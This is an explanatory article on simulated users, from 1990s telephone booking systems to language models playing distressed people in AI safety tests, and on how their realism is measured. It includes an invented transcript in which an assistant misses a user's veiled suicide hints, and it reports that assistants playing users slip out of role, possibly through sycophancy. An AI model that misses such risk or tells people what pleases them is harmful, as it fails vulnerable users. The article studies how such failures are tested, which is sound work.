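# Simulated users in safety evaluations of AI assistants, and what research on spoken dialogue systems shows about their differences from real users

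## What simulated users are and what they are used for

A simulated user is a program that plays the human side of a conversation, so that developers can train or test a dialogue system without people. Researchers have built such programs since the 1990s for spoken dialogue systems, such as those that book tickets by telephone. Today the simulated user is usually a language model with written instructions to act as a customer, a patient or a person in distress, and the system being tested is an AI assistant. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional or distressed users, describes this as now standard practice in mental-health safety testing.

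The telephone systems came first, and they are simple enough to show what a simulated user is for.

### A telephone booking system around 2000

In 2000 the US defence research agency DARPA funded a trial in which recruited callers rang nine automated travel systems to try to book trips. *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*, by Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, reproduces one of the task sheets, which describes a trip from Phoenix to Seoul on Wednesday, October 11, returning on Sunday the 15th, with American Airlines preferred and no hotel or rental car.

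A spoken dialogue system has five parts. A speech recogniser estimates which words the caller said. A language-understanding component reduces those words to a simple record of what the caller meant, such as "destination: Seoul". A dialogue manager keeps track of the call and chooses the system's next action. A language generator puts that action into a sentence, and a synthesiser speaks it.

The dialogue manager represents a booking as a set of fields, called slots, for the origin, destination, departure date and departure time. Each slot is unknown, known or confirmed, and the state of the dialogue is the combined status of all the slots. The dialogue policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. It determines whether the system opens with "How can I help you?" or with a narrow question about the departure city, and whether it checks an answer or moves on.

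Checking what the caller said mattered because speech recognisers of the period made many mistakes. As late as 2013, *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) put word error rates at 15% to 30% in places like cars and public spaces. If a system hears "New York", it can ask whether New York is correct, which takes an extra turn. Or it can include the city in its next question, "And on what date do you want to go to New York?", and rely on the caller to object if the city is wrong. This is quicker if the system heard correctly, but otherwise the caller has to interrupt and correct the mistake. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) notes that this can be slow and difficult.

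### Why people were not enough

Experts at first wrote dialogue policies by hand, usually as flow charts. Frampton and Lemon (2009), in *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trace the idea of learning a policy by reinforcement learning to a 1997 paper by Levin and Pieraccini. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that have led to higher total reward. Nobody knows the right action at each point of a call, but the designer only has to give a numerical score for how well the whole call went.

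Suppose the designer awards 20 points for a correct booking and deducts 1 point per turn. Asking "is that correct?" then loses one point. If the question always catches an error that would otherwise ruin the booking, it gains an average of 20 points times the chance that the recogniser misheard, so asking raises the expected score whenever that chance is above 5%. But the calculation also depends on the callers. The question wastes a turn if most of them correct a wrong city without prompting, and it catches very few errors if they say "yes" to everything to get on with the call. A policy is therefore best only for a particular population of callers, and the learning program needs such a population to learn from.

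Recorded calls were an obvious source of data, but there were far too few of them. Schatzmann and colleagues compare collections of around a thousand annotated dialogues with a system whose dialogue could be in about 10⁸⁷ different states. Recordings also show only how callers responded to the system that made them. If that system always asked "is that correct?", the recordings contain no evidence of what callers do when a system doesn't ask.

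A dialogue system can learn from live callers on a small scale. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2000) trained NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey, this way. During training, 54 AT&T employees held 311 complete conversations with the system, which chose at random between two sensible actions in each of 42 situations. These choices allow 2⁴² possible policies, about 4.4 trillion, whereas an ordinary trial with human callers compares a handful. The learned policy raised the rate at which callers completed their tasks. The method worked because Singh and colleagues had reduced the dialogue state to seven variables and fixed all the other choices by hand.

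Bigger systems needed far more training conversations. Young and colleagues put the number at around 100,000 for a real-world system. The eight systems in the second DARPA trial, in 2001, gathered a total of 1,242 calls in six months. At that rate, collecting 100,000 conversations would take about forty years. A learning system also has to try out different actions, and Frampton and Lemon point out that real users can't be expected to put up with a system when most of its actions may be unreasonable.

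A simulated user hangs up in frustration only if someone programs it to. In the usual procedure, as Schatzmann and colleagues describe it, researchers first fit a statistical model of the caller to whatever recordings they have. They then train the dialogue manager against that model for as many calls as it needs, including with strategies that no recorded system used. The ability to try new strategies is the method's great attraction, but also its weakness, because the simulated caller must still respond in situations missing from the recordings, and researchers have nothing to check those responses against.

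### Language models as users

Modern assistants no longer fill in a form with four blanks, but researchers still have limited access to human users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) gives this as the reason researchers have turned to language models to write the user's turns.

Customer service is the case closest to the old booking line. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), one language model plays the customer of an airline or a shop and another has to help. The simulated customer works from a short instruction that states its goal. The assistant can look up and change records in a database, and it has to follow the company's rules. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. A later telecom version, described in *J-tau* (2026), gives the simulated customer its own tools,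 so the assistant has to talk the customer through fixing a phone.

Medical researchers have used simulated patients in the same way. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes an experiment in which people worked through medical scenarios with a language model's help. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a simulated user in place of each participant.

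Simulated users also stand in for people in distress, mainly because testing a chatbot on suicidal teenagers would be irresponsible. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians wrote ten profiles of simulated users whose suicide risk ranged from none to immediate and who differed in how open they were about it. The simulated user in *SAFE-Teen* (2026) is a teenager who talks to the chatbot for up to 20 exchanges, and clinicians checked whether its messages sounded real.

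These tests use many turns because a single message often isn't enough to show the danger. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) makes this argument and cites a finding that the model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit statements of suicidal thoughts but to only 51.9% of implicit ones.

In an invented example, a tester instructs a language model to play a 34-year-old man who lost his job last month, has thoughts of suicide, and will admit to them only if asked. The simulated user opens with "been clearing out my flat all week, giving most of it away, feels kind of peaceful". The assistant replies that decluttering can be freeing and suggests some charities that collect furniture. "Thanks," the simulated user writes, "won't be needing any of it." The assistant wishes him luck with the move. A third model then reads the transcript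 and scores it. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) uses a judge model to mark each reply as recognising the risk, partly recognising it or missing it. On that scale, both of the assistant's replies would probably count as misses.

The result of a test like this depends as much on the two lines the simulated user wrote as on the judge and the assistant, which get most of the attention. A real man in that position might have worded them differently, or might not have written to a chatbot at all.

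### Training, estimation and discovery

Developers use simulated users for three purposes, and how much those questions matter depends on the purpose. A simulator that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

The goal of training is a system that does well with people, and a simulated user need not be lifelike to help with that. Ai (2009), in *User Simulation for Spoken Dialog System Development*, compared several simulated students for a spoken tutoring system. One that gave random answers, within certain constraints, led to better teaching strategies than the ones that reproduced the statistics of real students. A plausible reason is that random answers push the learning system into situations that a typical student rarely creates. Ai ties the result to that one domain, so it doesn't justify using random users everywhere.

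Simulated users have to meet a stricter standard when they are used to estimate how often something happens. An airline may want to know what share of requests its assistant resolves, or a safety team how often an assistant encourages self-harm. Each simulated conversation then has to be one that a person could have had, and the simulator has to produce each kind of conversation about as often as people do. Schatzmann and colleagues wrote in 2006 that a user model must represent the statistical distribution over all types of user behaviour. Simulation is a tempting way to make such estimates even when it may not meet this standard, because human evaluation is expensive. *SimulatorArena* (2025), a benchmark that compares simulated users with real ones in maths tutoring and document writing, puts the cost of simulation at under 3% of the cost of human evaluation.

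Discovery means finding out whether an assistant ever does a certain thing. One transcript is enough to show that it does, provided that a real person could have typed the user's side. It doesn't matter how often simulated users prompt the behavior, and a tester may steer them towards it on purpose. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) has a design that suits this use. It paired each of five psychiatric vulnerabilities with each of six things a user might want from the conversation, making 30 simulated users, and ran them against nine chatbots. Real chatbot users probably don't divide evenly into those 30 types, and the paper says that its simulated users are not calibrated copies of real patients. The results can therefore show where a chatbot is weak, but not how many people it has failed.

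Safety tests meant to discover harmful behaviour often end up being used to estimate how common it is, because any batch of transcripts yields a percentage. Four terms help to keep these two uses apart. The harm rate is the share of conversations in which the assistant does the harmful thing that the test is looking for. The simulator gap is the difference between what a test finds with simulated users and what it would find with real ones. In the medical study, the models scored better with simulated users than with the human participants. An artefact is a feature of a simulated conversation that comes from the simulator and not from how people behave. People working from a script produce something similar. Callers in the 2000 DARPA trial read their answers off the task sheet and told the system they wanted to travel on "Wednesday, October 11th, 2000". Coverage is whether a simulator produces,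 however rarely, the kinds of conversation that real users produce.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one user in a hundred hints at suicidal thoughts without stating them, and that the assistant misses half of the hints but handles everything else well. The true harm rate is 0.5%. A test in which every simulated user drops hints will give a rate of 50%, while one in which simulated users only ever state their intentions outright will give a rate of roughly zero. Both results have a large simulator gap, but the second is worse because it comes from a failure of coverage. Anyone who knew that one user in a hundred hints could multiply the 50% by 0.01 to get the true rate, but no calculation can correct the zero, because the test included no users who hint.

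Developers of spoken dialogue systems learned to distrust simulated callers. Young and colleagues warn that a policy can score highly with the simulator it was trained on and then do poorly with real users. Language models simulate users far more fluently than anything available in 2000, yet *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) still lists a lack of realism and drift from real user behaviour among the known problems of simulators that rely on prompting alone. Which of the old faults carry over to safety tests of AI assistants? And does a fault that shifts a booking system's success rate by a few points matter more, or just differently, when the test measures a harm that occurs once in ten thousand conversations?

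## How a simulated user produces its turns

Suppose a caller wants to fly from Boston to New York on Friday morning and to know the price. A program that plays this caller needs a user policy, a rule that chooses the caller's next turn based on the conversation so far. Designs differ in how much of the conversation the rule uses and in whether the probabilities of possible next turns come from recorded calls, a developer's judgement or the training of a language model.

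Simulators for telephone systems mostly produced dialogue acts instead of words. A dialogue act records what a turn does, not how the caller phrases it, so "New York, please" and "I need to get to New York" both become *provide destination: New York*. In *ASR System Modeling for Automatic Evaluation and Optimization of Dialogue Systems*, Pietquin and Renals (2002) defend this by arguing that a dialogue policy only decides what to ask and when to confirm, so there is no benefit in simulating callers in finer detail. Acts are also far easier to generate than sentences. But a simulated caller can't be vague or rambling unless someone has defined an act for that.

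### Answering the last question

Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed the simplest statistical design, the bigram model, in 1997. Its entire user policy is a table of P(user action | last system action). A developer can fill in the table by counting actions in recorded calls. If the system asked for the departure city 200 times and callers named one 160 times, the probability of that response is 0.8. To produce a turn, the simulator finds the row for the system's last action and draws a response at random according to the probabilities in that row.

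In the original version, the simulated caller also drew the city at random, so it could give New York as its departure city and then as its destination. *Consistent Goal-Directed User Model for Realistic Man-Machine Task-Oriented Spoken Dialogue Simulation* (Pietquin, 2006) includes a train-booking log in which the caller asks to go from Brussels to Paris, changes the departure city to Paris when the system asks for confirmation, and then agrees to travel from Paris to Paris. With 50 equally likely cities, a simulated caller who hears the same question twice gives the same answer one time in 50. The length of a simulated call therefore depends on the number of cities in the database, which is unrelated to how callers behave.

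Using more of the conversation would help, but the table grows too fast. With 30 possible actions on each side, a bigram table has 900 entries. Including the previous exchange raises that to 810,000, far more than the recorded calls could fill. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young (2005), in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, found that even the bigram table was too big for their 697 recorded calls when each city counted as a separate response, so they had to take the cities out of the table and supply them from a goal.

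Levin, Eckert and Pieraccini restricted the table to responses that make sense. When the system requests an item A, P(provide A | request A) is the probability that the caller supplies it, and P(n | request A) is the probability that the caller volunteers n other items. Suppose a simulated caller names the departure city with probability 0.9 when asked, and adds nothing with probability 0.7, one further item with probability 0.2 and two with probability 0.1. It will usually say "Boston" and occasionally "Boston, on Friday morning". A developer can make callers more cooperative by raising the first probability, and more talkative by making larger values of n more likely. Levin and colleagues estimated a few of these numbers from a collection of air-travel enquiries and chose the rest by common sense.

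The model still bases each reply only on the system's last turn, so a simulated caller who asked for New York can ask for Chicago a moment later. When Schatzmann and colleagues fitted the model to the recorded calls, they gave each slot a single probability that the caller says yes to "is that correct?". The simulated caller therefore accepts a wrong city as often as a right one, and a system trained with it gains nothing by asking for confirmation.

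### Giving the caller a goal

Scheffler and Young (2001), in *Corpus-Based Dialogue Simulation for Automatic Strategy Learning and Evaluation*, gave the simulated user an explicit state. At the start of the call, the simulator draws a goal, such as a flight from Boston to New York on Friday morning, and keeps it until the end. The developers map every path a call can take in advance, as a network with branching points. At some branching points, the simulator chooses at random, using probabilities taken from recordings. For example, it might choose this way whether the caller's answer is an unintelligible mumble. At others, the goal determines the choice, so a caller with no return date always declines a return flight.

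This caller never asks for a flight from New York to New York. But as Schatzmann and colleagues point out in their 2006 survey, somebody has to specify all the paths, and the work depends heavily on the application. If the developers add a question to the booking system, they have to extend the network too.

Pietquin avoided the network by returning to Levin's short list of probabilities and making each one depend on the goal and a crude memory, as in P(provide A | request A, goal, memory). Each item in the goal has a value, a priority and a counter. The priority matters when the system asks the caller to give something up. If there are no flights before noon, a caller for whom the time has low priority will probably take an afternoon flight, but a caller for whom the destination has high priority won't accept a flight to another city. The counter records how often the item has come up, and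 the caller can become more likely to hang up as it rises.

Pietquin tested the model with a system that chose its questions at random. The simulated caller refused a later arrival and hung up when asked for its destination a third time. In the same example, the caller confirmed a trip to Brussels although its goal was to reach Paris, presumably because of an error in turning the acts into sentences. The behaviour is otherwise plausible, but Pietquin set some of the probabilities by hand because there was too little suitable data to estimate them all. The demonstration does not show that real callers lose patience at the third request rather than the second or the sixth.

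A goal specifies what the caller wants, but not what kind of person is calling. Suppose 30% of recorded callers are experts who give all their information at once, and the rest answer only what the system asks. A simulator that draws each turn from the pooled recordings will act like an expert on about 30% of turns in every call. Its overall counts will match the data, although no real caller behaves that way. The 2006 survey identifies this as a general weakness of models at the time, which reproduced the spread of behaviour in the data without keeping a caller's expertise or patience constant through a conversation.

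### A stack of things still to say

*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) introduced a design that became a standard tool. The simulated user's goal consists of constraints on what the caller is looking for and requests for information the caller wants. For the Boston caller, the constraints are the two cities, the day and the time, and the only request is the price. The simulator converts each constraint and request into a dialogue act and puts the acts on a stack, called the agenda, with a goodbye at the bottom.

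To produce a turn, the simulator draws a small number and takes that many acts off the top of its stack. When the system replies, the simulator adds a new act to the top for each piece of information in the reply. The goal determines which act it adds. If the system asks about the day, the simulator adds an answer with the right day, and if the system gets the city wrong, it adds a correction. The simulator then deletes duplicates and any requests that the system has already answered.

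Suppose n is 2 on the caller's opening turn. The caller says "I'd like to fly from Boston to New York", but the system misrecognizes "Boston" as "Austin" and replies, "From Austin to New York. What day?" The agenda then changes as follows.

| Event | Agenda afterwards, top item first |
|---|---|
| The simulator draws a goal | give origin, give destination, give day, give time, ask price, say goodbye |
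| The caller's opening turn pops two acts | give day, give time, ask price, say goodbye |
| The system repeats the wrong city and asks for the day | correct origin, give day, give time, ask price, say goodbye |
| The caller pops one act: "No, from Boston" | give day, give time, ask price, say goodbye |
| The system asks whether Boston is right | say yes, give day, give time, ask price, say goodbye |
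| The caller pops three acts: "Yes, on Friday, in the morning" | ask price, say goodbye |

When the system asked about the day, the caller made the correction first, so the answer stayed on the stack until the next turn. A bigram user would have lost the answer as soon as the system moved on to something else. The agenda also lets the caller continue when the system makes no sense, which happens often at the start of training, when a learning system acts almost at random. No recording shows how people respond to that, but the simulated caller takes the next act off the stack and tells the system something useful.

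The only randomness in choosing a turn is the value of n, which serves the same purpose as Levin's distribution over volunteered items. In 2007 the developers chose the distribution of n and the rules for pushing by hand. These choices were enough to train a working guide to bars, hotels and restaurants. In 145 of its 160 conversations with 40 people, the system recommended a suitable venue.

Two years later Schatzmann and Young (2009), in *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model*, estimated the probabilities from those 160 conversations. A recording shows what a caller said but not what the caller still planned to say, so their algorithm starts with every possible ordering of the agenda and follows each one through the conversation. It discards a stack whenever the caller's actual words couldn't have come off the top of it. It then adjusts the probabilities to favour the pushes that the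 surviving stacks required, and repeats the process. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers grouped the situations that lead to a push into about 30 types and the pushes into another 30, which leaves roughly 900 probabilities to estimate.

The simulated caller in the trained version can't relax or change a constraint, a rather serious limitation that Schatzmann and Young acknowledge. If there are no flights from Boston on Friday morning, a real person might try the evening, or Providence, or ask about Saturday, but the simulated caller sticks to Friday morning.

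### Adding the mishearing

Mishearings, such as "Boston" becoming "Austin", come from a separate error model between the simulated caller and the system, not from the agenda. This error model matters as much as the simulated caller. In the earlier booking example, "is that correct?" was worth asking only if the chance of a mishearing was above 5%. If the simulator never introduces errors, that chance is zero and the question wastes a turn. A system trained this way learns never to confirm, so it won't check for mishearings on real telephone lines.

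The error model of Pietquin and Renals handles each piece of information separately. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the error rate for that kind of information, the model substitutes another value of the same kind, such as one city for another. It then attaches a confidence score, which represents the recogniser's estimate of whether its result is correct. The model draws this score from one distribution for errors and another for correct results. These distributions overlap, as they do for real recognisers, so a system that rejects everything below some score will reject some correct results and accept some wrong ones.

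Error rates differ between kinds of information, and a system can learn to exploit this. Pietquin and Renals trained a system that sold computers from a database of 350 configurations. It favoured none of four useful questions until they added an error model, after which it learned to ask about things that speech recognisers process accurately, such as the amount of memory, before asking about the brand.

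The procedure leaves out some of what makes mishearing difficult in practice. It is as likely to replace Boston with Chicago as with Austin, though a real recogniser is more likely to confuse names that sound alike. It also draws each error independently, so it rarely simulates a caller with a strong accent whom the recogniser mishears five times in a row.

Filisko and Seneff (2005) built a simulated user for flight booking that spoke its turns through a speech synthesizer, drawing on an existing collection of dialogues. They used it to study how a system recovers from city names missing from its vocabulary. Synthesized speech may not be necessary for every purpose. *Investigation of Error Simulation Techniques for Learning Dialog Policies* (2019) compared errors made at the level of sound with errors introduced directly into text. The two methods had comparable effects on the distribution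 of word errors, confidence scores and the system's understanding, and the study recommends the text method because it is faster and simpler.

A simulated user that only exchanges text leaves out the timing of speech as well as recognition errors. It receives the system's whole message, writes a whole message back and then waits. A person on the telephone can cut in with "no, Boston" while the system is still talking, and a system that confirms the city by repeating it in the next question relies on callers to interrupt if it's wrong. People also pause halfway through a date, and the system may mistake the pause for the end of the turn. Adding a written "um" doesn't reproduce that timing problem. These omissions matter little for an assistant whose real users type, but a text-only test of a voice assistant leaves out difficulties that spoken-dialogue researchers built error models to include.

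### Instructions in place of probabilities

When the simulated user is a language model, the developer writes its instructions in ordinary English, usually including a persona, a goal and a stopping rule. For the Boston caller they might read: "You are a busy sales manager. You want to fly from Boston to New York on Friday morning and need to know the price. Don't give all the details at once. When you have a booking, write END." For each turn, the model receives these instructions and the conversation so far, then writes the user's next message.

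A language model instructed to play the user avoids several limits of earlier simulators. It can use the entire conversation, whereas a bigram table used only one action. It writes sentences, so a simulated caller can be curt or confused without anyone defining a dialogue act for it. If there's no flight on Friday morning, it can ask about the evening. It doesn't need a hand-drawn network or frequency counts, and the same model can play a patient or a teenager when its instructions are changed.

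When a language model plays the user, developers can't see the probabilities behind its behaviour. In Levin's model, the chance that a caller volunteers two extra items is a number that developers can check against recordings and correct. Telling a language model "Don't give all the details at once" has some effect on that chance, but developers can only find out how much by running a few hundred conversations and counting. Behaviour that the instructions don't specify comes from the model's training, and most of the models that testers use were trained to be assistants.

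*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such instructions work. The researchers told the model that it was a human user with a particular aim, that users make typos, and that "they tend to be lazy because typing requires effort". They also told it to reveal information over several turns and not to overdo any of this. They tried several versions of the prompt and kept the one that best predicted real users' messages, so the prompt was reasonably good, although a better one may exist.

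In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A real user who wanted to know would have no answer to give. GPT-4o, prompted to play the user, offered one in about 61% of 2,000 trials, slipping out of the user's role and back into that of a helpful assistant.

In another test, the assistant failed to answer the user's question and proposed a different topic. GPT-4o, playing the user, kept to its original question 71% of the time and accepted the new topic the other 29%.

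### Models trained on what users write

Naous and colleagues built an alternative, UserLM, by training a language model to write the user's side of conversations. Their data came from WildChat, a collection of 478,498 English conversations between people and ChatGPT. They first removed near-duplicates, because one template accounted for 81,196 conversations, and then trained on 343,951 of the remaining conversations. No user's conversations appeared in both the training and test data.

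UserLM is trained to predict the user's next message from the conversation so far, whereas an assistant is ordinarily trained to predict the assistant's reply. Suppose a real user typed "need flight boston to ny fri", then "morning", then "how much is that", and left after the answer. This conversation gives four training examples. In three of them, the model predicts one of the user's messages from everything that preceded it. In the fourth, it predicts a special marker after the last reply that means the user has left, so it learns when to end a conversation from where real users ended theirs.

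To make the simulator steerable, the researchers also had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted and placed the summary at the start of each example. Without a summary, a tester can't direct the simulated user towards a task, but if the summary contains every detail, the model just copies it. The summaries therefore gave only the general aim, such as getting a flight to New York, and left the specifics and the wording to the model.

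The table compares the larger version, UserLM-8b, with two prompted assistants. Where it was possible, the researchers also calculated the figure for real users.

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages (%) | 66.1 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Words copied from the stated aim (%) | 9.7 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending where the real user did (score out of 100) | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
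| Rated human-written by an AI-text detector (%) | 0.04 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role (%) | 80.2 | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeping to the original question (%) | 88.7 | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

The figures in *Flipping the Dialogue* support the claim that a better assistant isn't reliably a better simulated user, which is weaker than the paper's own summary that better assistants make worse simulators. GPT-4o did much worse than GPT-4o mini at ending the conversation, staying in role and keeping to its question, but its opening messages were more varied and it copied less. Results for the two Llama assistants were also mixed. The larger one kept to its question more often (78% against 55%) but slipped out of the user's role more often. All four models are now old, and two pairs are limited evidence of a trend.

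There is better evidence that assistant training itself makes a model worse at simulating users. Naous and colleagues repeated UserLM's training, starting from a Llama model already trained as an assistant instead of the base model. Both versions were trained on the same million or so examples of what users write. The version that began as an assistant received a human-written score of 57% from the detector, compared with 80% for the other, and copied more than three times as many words from its stated aim. It was slightly better at keeping to its role and its question, so assistant training mainly harmed its style and how it revealed what it wanted.

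Developers train an assistant to give complete, well-organised answers and to go along with what the other party wants. A real user booking a flight might leave out the date until asked, ignore the suggestion of a hotel and close the window without a word once the price appears. An evaluator can prompt an assistant to imitate each of these behaviours, but the prompt has to work against habits that training has reinforced in every kind of conversation. Naous and colleagues suspect that simulated users change topic readily because of sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to please whoever they are talking to, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

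The choice of simulated user also changed how good an assistant appeared to be. With GPT-4o as the assistant on 65 maths and coding tasks, the success rate was 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues call the lower figure more realistic, but in many of the maths conversations UserLM-8b probably never gave the assistant all the information it needed. Every piece of information in the maths problems was necessary for the solution, and UserLM-8b revealed on average only 76.5% of the pieces, against 97.1% for GPT-4o. Most of the drop in success came from these problems, where the rate fell from 85% to 46%, while in coding it fell only from 70% to 63%.

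Some of that behaviour came from the set-up. The researchers discarded any message from UserLM-8b longer than 25 words, because long messages tended to reveal the whole problem, and they prevented it from ending the conversation. UserLM-8b also added requirements of its own in 44% of conversations, such as that a function be named "rabbit". Real users also leave things out and think of new demands, but the experiment doesn't show how often, because no people attempted these 65 tasks. It does show that replacing one simulated user with another can change the same assistant's success rate by 17 points.

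Training on real users' messages seems to help even when the training method differs. USP-8b, an earlier model trained on about 95,000 conversations from another collection, beat both prompted GPT models on all six measures in the table. But these models imitate the people in their data, which for UserLM means a broad mixture of ChatGPT users. Naous and colleagues leave the simulation of particular groups to future work. A tester can get a prompted assistant to play the laid-off 34-year-old from the earlier example just by describing him, but UserLM would probably need further training on conversations with people in his position. Such conversations are hard to collect in any quantity.

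## How likeness to real users was first measured

Naous and colleagues compared UserLM with real users on several measures, but most of the researchers who built the first simulated callers made no such comparison. Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini published the bigram model without fitting it to recorded calls, and Pietquin didn't test how realistic the goal-based model's calls were. Scheffler and Young (1999) did compare their simulated dialogues with real ones. By 2001 they had shown that their simulated callers reached their goals about as often as real callers did, and in a similar number of turns.

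Two sets of calls can agree on those figures and still contain very different conversations. In 2005, Schatzmann and colleagues divided the problem into two questions. Could a real user have given this response at this point in the call? Do the simulated calls together show the variety of real ones? A simulator can do well on the first and badly on the second. If every simulated caller is clear and well prepared, each turn is something a person might have said, but the calls leave out real users who mumble, have second thoughts or hang up.

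### Matching single turns

To test single turns, researchers take a recorded call that the simulator wasn't trained on and stop it after one of the system's turns. They give the simulator the conversation up to that point and the caller's goal, and compare its response with what the caller actually did. A simulated action counts as correct if it matches any action in the real response. Two percentages follow:

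precision = 100 × correct simulated actions / all simulated actions

recall = 100 × correct simulated actions / all real actions

Suppose a caller is leaving from Boston, but the system repeats the departure city as "Oslo" and asks for the destination. The real caller takes two actions, saying no and giving the departure city again. The simulated caller takes three, giving the departure city, the destination and the date. Only the departure city matches, so precision is 33% (one of three simulated actions) and recall is 50% (one of two real actions). A simulated caller who recited every detail at every turn would have high recall and low precision. To get a single ranking, researchers combine precision (P) and recall (R) as F = 2PR/(P + R), which is 40% here.

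The simulated caller's score was reduced for giving the destination, even though the system had just asked for it. In their 2006 survey, Schatzmann and colleagues accept the criticism that these measures heavily penalise believable responses that happen not to be in the recording.

The penalty also wrongly favours simulators that leave out less common replies. Georgila, Henderson and Lemon (2006), in *User Simulation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, give the example of a question to which 90% of real callers reply with their departure city and 10% ask for help. A simulated caller who always names the city, and so never asks for help, matches the recordings 90% of the time. One who asks for help as often as real callers do matches only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

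Perplexity, a measure from language modelling, avoids this fault. It depends on how much probability the simulator gave to the things callers really did. For a recorded sequence of m actions,

H = −(1/m) log₂ P(a₁, a₂, …, aₘ), and perplexity = 2^H.

If a simulator gives four successive actions the probabilities ½, ¼, ½ and ¼, their product is 1/64, H is 1.5 and the perplexity is about 2.8. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely actions each time. In the help example, the simulator that matches real callers has a perplexity of about 1.4. The one that never asks for help has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to an action that one caller in ten took.

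The drawback of that sensitivity is that a single low-probability action can dominate the result. Changing the last probability in the sequence from ¼ to 1/1024 raises the perplexity from 2.8 to 11.3. Georgila and colleagues saw this problem in simulators that took more of the context into account. Some matched real turns more often than simpler versions did but had worse perplexity, because they gave very low probabilities to events missing from their training data.

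All of these measures also keep the simulator close to the recordings. The test restores the real conversation before every turn, so it can't show whether a simulated caller's small oddities would add up to a bizarre call. According to the 2006 survey, low perplexity on old calls also doesn't guarantee sensible responses to a new dialogue policy, which the simulator has to respond to during training.

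### Comparing whole sets of calls

Researchers let the simulated user hold complete conversations and compare their statistics with those of real calls. Schatzmann and colleagues proposed many measures for this comparison. Some are general, such as the number of turns in a call and the number of actions in a turn. Others concern style, including how often each type of dialogue act occurs and how often callers supply a detail when asked for it. The rest cover how many callers reach their goal and how long they take.

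A simulator can easily match any one of these measures. If real calls last 20 turns on average, a developer can make every simulated caller hang up after exactly 20 turns and match the average perfectly, even if the callers talk nonsense. A simulator is much less likely to match all the measures by accident, but using all of them leaves no single number for ranking two simulators.

One way to get a single number is to measure the distance between two histograms, for example of how often real and simulated callers perform each type of dialogue act. If pᵢ is the share of real actions that are of type i and qᵢ is the simulated share, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

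D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ).

D(P‖Q) is zero when the histograms P and Q are identical. Swapping P and Q changes the result, so researchers usually average D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) to get a symmetrised version.

This distance isn't very sensitive to rare behaviour. Suppose special requests make up 5% of real callers' actions but only 1% of simulated callers' actions. The symmetrised distance is about 0.05, roughly the same as for a moderate imbalance between two common actions, where real callers divide evenly and simulated callers divide 63 to 37. If simulated callers make no special requests at all, the distance is infinite, though in a small sample the requests may be missing by chance.

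The histogram also ignores order, so shuffling the actions in every call would leave the distance at zero. Cuayáhuitl, Renals and colleagues (2005), in *Human-Computer Dialogue Simulation Using Hidden Markov Models*, partly solved this problem. They fitted one statistical model to the real calls and another to the simulated calls, each describing how a conversation moves from state to state, and measured the distance between the two models. Pietquin and Hastie (2012), in *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations*, also object that Kullback-Leibler divergence gives more weight to differences in the average than to differences in the spread. A simulator with the right average and far too little variety can therefore score better than one whose average is slightly off.

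### The Communicator comparison

In their 2005 study, Schatzmann and colleagues used these turn-matching scores and corpus statistics to test the bigram, Levin and Pietquin simulators. They had 697 recorded calls from four of the DARPA Communicator travel systems, built by AT&T, BBN, Carnegie Mellon and SRI. They trained each simulator on 90% of the calls and tested it on the rest.

| Simulator | Precision on test calls (%) | Recall on test calls (%) |
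|---|---|---|
| Bigram | 17.8 | 21.7 |
| Levin | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Pietquin | 40.2 | 33.4 |

Levin's model, which restricts simulated callers to sensible responses, had twice the precision of the bigram model. Pietquin's model also gave the caller a goal, which added only about two more points on each measure. Even these scores may be too high because, according to Georgila and colleagues, they appear to come from each simulator's single most likely response, whereas a running simulator draws its responses at random.

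Each simulator then produced 150 complete calls. Schatzmann and colleagues couldn't obtain any of the four original dialogue managers, so they wrote a new one that behaved like an average of them. This weakens the comparison, because some differences between real and simulated calls could come from the new system. To partly correct for this, they treated the spread among the four real systems as a target range. A simulator whose results fell inside that range differed from real callers no more than callers to one system differed from callers to another.

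The bigram model's results fell far outside the range. Its simulated callers said too much in each turn and cooperated so poorly that the system ended many calls before making a booking. The other two models matched the real averages well. Calls simulated with Pietquin's model came within two turns of the real average length, and both models reproduced the number of actions per turn almost exactly, including its spread. Their simulated callers supplied requested details about as reliably as real callers did.

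But all three simulators produced whole calls that varied too little in length. They also produced too few actions that the system couldn't interpret. In the recordings, these often came from callers who wanted something the booking form had no slot for, such as a window seat or insurance for a rental car. The simulated calls looked fairly realistic at the opening, where the caller gives the cities and dates, but were less convincing later, where callers change their bookings and look for other flights.

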